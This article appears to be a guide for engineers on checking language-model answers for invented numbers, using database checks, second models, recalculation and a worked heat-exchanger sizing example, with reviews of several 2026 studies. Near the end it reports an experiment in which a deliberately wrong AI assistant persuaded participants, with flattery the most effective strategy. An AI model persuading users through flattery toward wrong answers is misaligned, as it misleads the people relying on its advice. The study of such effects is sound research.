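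The test probably overstates the judge's accuracy, because more than half of all the errors in the study came from Qwen3-235B, the weakest of the four models, and a strong checker finds a weak generator's errors more easily than a strong generator's. On questions about formation energies, which ask for a number, the judge missed nearly half of the errors, and about half of its flags were false alarms. It still caught more errors than the database check, because the software often failed to match the value in the answer to the right record.

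A model's own confidence was a weaker guide than the database check. The models' estimates of the chance that their answers were right differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 13.9 percentage points. A score based on the share of checked claims that passed differed by 9.3 points.

### What can't the software read?

The software can check an answer only if it can extract a usable claim from it. It found one in 92% of the answers about formation energy and 80% of those about formulas, but in only 54% of those about space groups. Even a complete database could not have helped check the rest.

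A check can also look far more effective than it is if the software misreads the models' answers. Polat and colleagues tried the loop on 35 physical constants, and accuracy first appeared to rise from 84% to 99%. They then went through the 29 recorded errors line by line and found that about 23 were correct answers from which the software had dropped the exponent, reading a number like 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ as 1.602. When the loop asked for the value again, the model wrote it in a form the software could read, and the software counted a correction. With the fault fixed, accuracy rose from 95.0% to 95.7%.

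The isotope test initially had the same kind of fault. The first version of the software misread numbers with commas and put the error rate at 40%. After repairing it, the researchers found a rate of 11.3%. Such mistakes are repeatable, so someone who reads the flagged answers can find the cause and fix it for every later answer. That is harder with a model judge, which may give a different reason each time.

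### When the fact is right and the answer is still wrong

Engineers usually want a fact to calculate something else. To test whether correcting facts improves the final answer, the researchers set 52 tasks, such as calculating a molar mass from a formula or picking the more stable of two phases. The final answers were right 83% of the time without any check and 80% of the time with the loop, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

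The loop often corrected claims that didn't matter. It flagged claims in 58% of the answers, but 203 of the 205 flags in an audit had no bearing on the result. It fixed only 28% of the final answers that were wrong because of a wrong fact. It also made models rewrite their answers, which introduced errors into 8% of the final answers that had been right.

It also didn't check the arithmetic. Ampicillin (C₁₆H₁₉N₃O₄S) has a molar mass of 349.4 grams per mole. If a model gives the correct formula but adds up the atomic masses to 394.4, the formula passes and the wrong total goes into the next step of the design.

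The researchers therefore had the software calculate the final quantity from the verified fact and give the model the result whenever it differed from the model's answer. Accuracy rose from 83% to 90%. The change corrected 19 answers and made 5 correct ones wrong. The improvement again came mostly from one model, Qwen, which rose from 73% to 100%. DeepSeek fell from 96% to 92%, and GPT-5.5 rose only from 71% to 73%. The paper says GPT-5.5 had no room to improve, which is odd because it failed more than a quarter of the tasks. Some of its answers may have lacked a clear final value. Such answers count as wrong, and a calculation can't correct them.

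By this point, the software is calculating the answer and the model is mainly writing it up. For a simple value such as a molar mass, an engineer could skip the model. The approach makes more sense when the model has to choose which calculation to run.

A physical law helps in a different way, because it constrains several numbers at once. Suppose a model sizes a heat exchanger in which 2 kg/s of water cools from 80 to 40 °C while 3 kg/s warms from 20 to 50 °C. With a heat capacity of 4.18 kJ/kg·K for water, the hot side gives up 334 kW and the cold side gains 376 kW. This violates energy conservation, so at least one of the flow rates or temperatures must be wrong. The check doesn't identify which one, so in the terms of the identity, it gives good detection but no repair unless the engineer is sure of all the numbers except one.

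### When a correct value fails the check

An accurate reference value can still be the wrong one to compare with. The Materials Project's band gaps come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method for calculating a material's properties from quantum mechanics. The version the project used underestimates measured band gaps by 1 to 2 eV. Language models usually give measured values. For gallium nitride, the measured value is about 3.4 eV, but this kind of calculation usually gives less than 2 eV.

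When Polat and colleagues compared the models' band gaps with these calculated references, the software flagged 116 "errors". Of these, 107 were correct experimental values. Once the researchers accepted either the measured or the calculated value, the error rate fell from 34.6% to zero. (34.6% of the 175 readable band gaps in the uncorrected run is only about 61, so the 116 flags must come from a larger set of answers.)

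Such a flag does more harm inside a correction loop than on an engineer's list. The models adopted the reference value in the great majority of cases, which is why repair worked so well, and they would probably have adopted a misleading value too. A loop using these references could have replaced a hundred correct band gaps with values that matched a database record but were too low by an electronvolt or more.

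The loop turned a few correct answers about physical constants into wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 got all 35 constants right without the loop, but with it Claude got one wrong and GPT-5.5 got two wrong. The reference for the Sackur–Tetrode constant used an older convention for standard pressure, and updating it eliminated both models' errors.

Formation energies were much less affected. The calculated values apply at absolute zero and the measured ones at 298 K, but they differ by only 0.11 eV per atom on average, which is within the 0.15 eV tolerance. Accepting either kind of value lowered the error rate only from 33.7% to 31.3%.

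A check that accepts either value will also pass a calculated band gap when a designer needs the measured one. Labeling each claim's value as measured or calculated avoids this problem, because the software can then compare it with a reference of the same kind. Similar mismatches can easily occur with ordinary engineering data, for example when the software compares the strength of cold-worked brass with a record for annealed brass.

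### Can a simulation replace the missing record?

New materials often have no database record, so a check could calculate the property instead. *PHYVER* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in four steps. First, a language model splits a claim into the material, the conditions and the claimed properties, and a second program generates a matching three-dimensional arrangement of atoms. A fast approximate simulation then heats and cools the arrangement to find a stable, low-energy form. Next, DFT calculates properties such as the energy and the gap between electron levels. Finally, the language model compares the results with the claim and rates the claim on a five-level scale from false to true.

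The researchers compared this with GPT-5.1 judging the text alone, on claims that experts had rated on the same scale. With the simulations, the average distance from the experts' rating fell from 1.54 levels to 1.20, and the share of verdicts within one level of it rose from 50% to 70%. GPT-5.1 also interpreted the simulations, so the gain doesn't come from a stronger language model.

The result is modest, though. If the experts' ratings were spread evenly over the five levels, a system that always answered "uncertain" would also be off by 1.20 levels on average, and within one level 60% of the time.

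One of the published cases suggests that the system can reach the expected verdict for the wrong reason. The claim was that phosphorus atoms squeezed between the atoms of a silicon crystal are unstable compared with phosphorus atoms that replace silicon. The system simulated only the squeezed-in arrangement and found large forces on the atoms. It rated the claim possibly false, and the experts had rated it false. But large forces are a sign of instability, which would support the claim, and the system had no simulation of the other arrangement for comparison. The experts' rating is also surprising, since phosphorus normally replaces silicon atoms when manufacturers add it to a crystal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparative claims need a calculation of both sides.

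The paper's opening example has a related problem. It gives a calculated band gap of 0.67 eV for an aluminium-zinc alloy that a claim describes as a semiconductor. Alloys of these two metals conduct electricity and have no band gap, so the structure used in the calculation doesn't represent the alloy. This kind of error is as misleading as using a database record for the wrong material, and it is harder to notice.

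### Does adding more layers help?

InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, from November 2026, benchmarks six "reliability layers", which are checks stacked on top of a model's output. InfoQ is trade press, so its results carry less weight than those of a peer-reviewed study. The benchmark measured yield as well as accuracy. Voting and self-correction failed to recover lost accuracy and only withheld doubtful records. Deterministic checks, which always give the same verdict on the same input, did better than paid models. The initial data extraction limited how much the whole system could deliver.

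In the example from the first section, the check raised accuracy from 80% to 90% but lowered the yield, leaving the engineer with 72 right numbers instead of 80. A database can increase that count by supplying the right values for some of the flagged numbers, which withholding them can't do.

InfoQ recommends replacing generation with lookups where possible. The opinion post *stop asking large language models to verify large language* makes a similar argument about checking. Ordinary software can check whether a DOI (the permanent identifier of a paper) leads anywhere, or whether a quotation appears in a document. The post would use language models only for tasks such as comparing what two passages claim.

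In an industrial example from Microsoft (2026), software copies known fields directly from the source data, so the language model never writes them and can't fabricate numbers there. An automatic test confirms for every record that the copied value equals the original. The test doesn't check whether the source is correct, so a wrong transition temperature in a materials database, like the 109 K for ordinary iron selenide, would pass the test unchanged.

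## How can an engineer set up a check that catches invented numbers?

The procedure below starts with an answer the generator has already given. The engineer should confirm as many of its numbers as possible by calculation or against a source. A second model helps mainly by showing which of the remaining numbers to look up first.

1. List every number in the answer with its unit, its conditions, the item it describes and its source. Include numbers that the answer uses without stating, such as an assumed temperature. This step is judgement, but it suits the errors that researchers found in data extraction, where models often attached a real number to the wrong material or sample.
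2. For each number, write down how large a difference would matter to the design. An engineer who sees both answers first may talk himself into accepting whatever gap he finds. This is also judgement.
3. Ask a capable model from another family for each value, in a new conversation, giving the conditions but not the first answer. Experiments on anchoring support hiding the answer. The evidence for choosing another family is weaker.
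4. Recompute every number that follows from others, in a spreadsheet or a script. Experiments support this step. In the test by Polat and colleagues, more answers were right when software calculated the final quantity.
5. Open the cited source and find the number in it, then compare the material and conditions with those on the list. Tests against databases support checking against a record, provided that the record describes the same thing.
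6. Take two groups of numbers to a handbook, a qualified person or a physical test. The first is the numbers on which the models differ by more than the tolerance. The second is the numbers that would be dangerous or expensive to get wrong, even if the models agree. Experiments show that disagreement helps to find errors. Where to draw the line for high-consequence numbers is judgement.

To check a number, an engineer should ask a second AI the original question before showing it the first one's answer. A guide from Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, recommends a method called "tweedledumming" that leaves this step until near the end. The user shows a second AI the first one's answer, asks for a correction, pastes it back to the first and repeats this until the two largely agree. The user then asks the second AI to answer the original question independently. By that point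 it has read several versions of the first AI's answer, so its own is no longer independent unless the user starts a new conversation. The method may work well for the guide's example, a vague question about complying with the rules, where the first AI's main fault was not asking which country's rules applied.

Two models are usually enough for step 3. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a formula for how often advisers disagree on yes-or-no questions. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, two advisers disagree on 18% of questions, five show some disagreement on 41%, and ten on 65%. A majority of the ten would be very reliable, but an engineer who looked up every disagreement would have to check most of the list. Real models also share errors, so adding models improves the majority's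 accuracy less than the formula suggests.

### A worked example

A plant has to cool 2.0 kg/s of water from 60 to 30 °C. Cooling water enters the heat exchanger at 20 °C and leaves at 30 °C, and the two streams run in opposite directions (counterflow). Suppose an engineer asks a model how much surface area the exchanger needs. The response gives 9.2 m², based on an overall heat-transfer coefficient of 1,500 W/m²·K, which it describes as typical for water. This coefficient is the rate at which heat passes through each square metre of surface for each degree of temperature difference between the streams.

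Most of this answer can be recomputed. The heat capacity of water is in any steam table, and it stays within 1% of 4.18 kJ/kg·K between 20 and 60 °C. The duty, which is the heat the exchanger must transfer, is

2.0 × 4.18 × (60 − 30) = 251 kW.

The cooling water has to absorb the same amount of heat, so its flow is

251 / (4.18 × (30 − 20)) = 6.0 kg/s.

The streams differ by 30 K at the hot end (60 − 30) and 10 K at the cold end (30 − 20). For an exchanger, the right average of these is the log-mean temperature difference,

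(30 − 10) / ln(30 / 10) = 18.2 K.

The area is the duty divided by the coefficient and by this temperature difference. With a coefficient of 1,500 W/m²·K, the area is 9.2 m², so the model's arithmetic is correct. Only the coefficient is left to check, and the calculation provides no evidence for it.

*Fundamentals of Heat and Mass Transfer*, a standard textbook by Incropera and DeWitt, lists 850 to 1,700 W/m²·K as representative overall heat transfer coefficients for water-to-water heat exchangers. The table shows how the area changes across that range.

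| Overall coefficient, W/m²·K | Area, m² |
|---|---|
| 850 | 16.2 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 |
| 1,500 | 9.2 |
| 1,700 | 8.1 |

The published range makes 1,500 plausible, but the same range equally supports any area from 8.1 to 16.2 m². If the second model also answers 1,500, both models may have learned it from similar tables of typical values, so their agreement is weak evidence about this exchanger. The number is still fabricated as a claim about this exchanger, because no source or measurement connects it to the equipment.

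If the second model answers 1,000, both could be right under different conditions. Deposits build up on the surfaces in service, and designers allow for them by adding a fouling resistance. A total fouling resistance of 0.00033 m²·K/W lowers a clean exchanger's coefficient from 1,500 to about 1,000 W/m²·K, since 1/1,500 + 0.00033 is about 1/1,000. The engineer should ask both models again, stating whether the surfaces are clean or fouled, the exchanger type and the water velocities. A neutral question would be, "What is the overall heat-transfer coefficient of a shell-and-tube exchanger with fresh water at 1 m/s on both sides, including fouling, and what is the source?"

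If the engineer buys 9.2 m² and the coefficient is actually 1,000, the hot water leaves at about 35 °C instead of 30 °C, and the exchanger transfers only 82% of the required heat. The engineer would use this kind of calculation to set the tolerance in step 2. For example, with a 10% margin on the area, the coefficient can be about 9% lower than assumed before the exchanger becomes too small.

The flow arrangement also belongs on the list. A common shell-and-tube design sends the tube-side water down the shell and back, so part of the flow isn't counterflow. For one shell pass and two tube passes, the standard correction factor at these temperatures is 0.81, which raises the required area from 13.8 m² to 17.0 m². If both streams ran in the same direction, they would have to leave at the same temperature, 30 °C, which no finite area can achieve. A checker given only "9.2 m² at 1,500 W/m²·K"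 can't find either problem.

The engineer could settle the coefficient by getting the manufacturer's thermal rating for the exchanger, with the flows and fouling allowance stated. If the plant runs a similar unit on similar water, the engineer can also measure that unit's flows and temperatures and calculate the coefficient from them. Either method gives a value based on real equipment, which more queries to the language models cannot provide.

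### Can a second model's approval make people check less?

Checking one AI with another seems to be common. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, ITPro, 2026) reports a survey in which 36% of UK business leaders said they cross-check AI output with a different AI tool. Only 29% verified AI output "most of the time", and 31% did so only occasionally. More than half had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later proved wrong or misleading (56%).

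The survey doesn't show that cross-checking led to those decisions, and the article gives no sample size. GWI, the research company behind the survey, also has an interest in the subject, since its *AI without insight is just noise, so what’s the magic formula* offers GWI's survey data as an input for AI tools. The article calls 26% "more than half", a mistake a reader can catch without a second source.

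Cawley (2026), in *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'*, reported on a survey of 2,000 UK workers by O'Reilly and Censuswide. It found that 24% verified AI answers before proceeding, and 39% had acted on answers that proved inaccurate or unsuitable. These figures are self-reported, so experiments are better evidence of how agreement between models affects people.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people make 50 predictions each, such as whether a person in a census profile earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. The table shows how often participants who were right at first kept their answer when most of their three advisers were wrong.

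| Task | All three advisers wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Whether a defendant would reoffend | 42% | 75% |
| Whether a speed-dater wanted to meet again | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting adviser made people much more likely to keep a right answer. When two models give the same wrong coefficient, an engineer has no disagreement to warn them.

Agreement also helped people who had been wrong about income. They switched to the right answer 90% of the time when all three advisers gave it, compared with 46% when the advisers were split. Decisions were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks (73.7% against 70.6% for income), but five gave no further gain. So consulting more than one model can help on average but still do harm when they are all wrong. The advisers were simple statistical models with explanations by GPT-4o,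 and the participants weren't experts. An engineer who knows heat exchangers may keep a right answer more often, but probably not for a property he has never looked up.

#### Finding out whether the checker is any good

People might learn from experience which model to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using deliberately tricky two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. A separate group had got only 47% of the questions right. Participants discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group.

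When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants couldn't tell a good adviser from a bad one by talking to it, and the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one. Flattery was the strategy most associated with success, and conversations persuaded people more than a bare statement of the answer did. This is another reason to ask the checker for a value and a source rather than discuss the design with it.

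Engineers often work without feedback, because a wrong coefficient may not show up until the heat exchanger is running. They can get some feedback by testing the check on planted errors. An engineer could take 20 values from a handbook, change ten of them by 10% to 30%, and put all 20 through the check. The results give the share of errors it catches (recall) and the share of correct values it wrongly flags (the false-alarm rate) for that pair of models and that kind of data. The changes should be small, because absurd values are easier to catch than ordinary mistakes. Ten errors are too few for a precise result. If the check catches seven, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 35% to 93%. But if it catches only one or two, that is enough to show it shouldn't be relied on.

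#### When should a person overrule the models?

An engineer who distrusts a model can also reject a right number. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials, and people overrode it in 30.5%. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. These figures imply that people rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But right advice was three times as common, so most of their overrides were mistaken. Explanations and a breakdown of the advice made people follow it more often, whether or not it was right.

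An engineer's suspicion is a good reason to look up a number, but not to replace it. If 1,500 W/m²·K seems high, the next step is to get the manufacturer's rating rather than write in 1,000 from memory.

A colleague who gives a second opinion should also work without seeing the model's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined questions on which a model had low confidence. People who saw the model's top two answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answer did not show the same over-reliance. In the earlier example, the engineer could send the colleague the exchanger's type, flows and fouling conditions and ask for a coefficient.

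Opening a source after reading the model's answer can become a formality. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while searching for information with a chatbot, but some still relied too much on the chatbot, and some used it to verify its own answer. Opening more non-AI web pages did not predict higher accuracy. Step 5 should therefore end with a written record, such as the page and table where the number appears and the conditions printed there. An engineer who can't fill in those details hasn't confirmed the number. Recommending a written record is a judgement about good practice, since the study did not test it.

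### What does the check cost, and who sees the design?

Querying the second model is usually the quickest part of the check. If a design note contains 40 numbers and finding an independent source for each takes ten minutes, looking up all of them would take nearly seven hours. If 25 of the numbers can be calculated from the other 15, the engineer has to look up only those 15, which takes two and a half hours. The second model's answers help the engineer decide which of the 15 to look up first, and the numbers that affect the result most should also come early. In the example, a 1% error in the heat capacity changes the area by 1%, while the area varies by a factor of two across the published range for the coefficient. If time runs out, the engineer should mark the remaining numbers as unverified, even where the models agreed.

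Using models from different developers can also mean sending the design to more than one company, each with its own terms for storing data and using it in training. The neutral questions in step 3 reduce this problem, because the engineer can ask for a property without naming the client, the site or the product. But a series of narrow questions about an unusual alloy at an unusual temperature could still reveal what a company is developing.

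A review of the full reasoning is harder to keep private, because the checker has to read the document. The engineer can use a provider that the client has approved, or run an open model on the company's own computers. An open model may be a weaker checker than the best commercial ones, so the planted-error test is worth repeating with it. Under the code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US body, an engineer needs a client's or employer's prior consent to reveal their information, even for a cross-check, except where the law or the code allows or requires it.

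### Who is responsible if the number is wrong?

The engineer who approves the design is responsible for it. NSPE's code allows engineers to sign only documents prepared under their direction and control, in subjects where they are competent. In a 2024 case, the society's ethics board applied this rule to an engineer who had used AI tools to draft a report and a set of plans. He checked the report's main facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review, and they contained misaligned dimensions and lacked required safety features. The board did not object to the use of AI itself, but it found that he had failed to keep responsible charge of the plans, meaning control over the engineering decisions. It also objected to his putting the client's information into an AI tool without permission.

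The American Society of Civil Engineers holds in its policy statement on AI and engineering responsibility that AI cannot be accountable or replace a professional engineer's judgement. Licensing law differs between countries, and an employer or a supplier may also be liable for a failure. But an engineer can't transfer professional responsibility to a model, or to a second model that approved the first one's answer.

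Business leaders are less sure who is to blame. In the survey that Woollacott reported, 34% said the blame is shared, 23% put it on the organisation, 22% on the AI provider and 20% on the employee. A manager's approval may not be much of a check either. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, in which a third of managers and executives said they trust AI over their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of employees.

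The design record should therefore show what the responsible engineer relied on. For the exchanger, it would give the coefficient, the manufacturer's rating sheet it came from, the flows and fouling allowance on that sheet, and the name of the person who checked them. It should not cite agreement between two models as the source of the coefficient. It can still list the models and versions used, so that anyone who later finds an error can identify other numbers that went through the same check.
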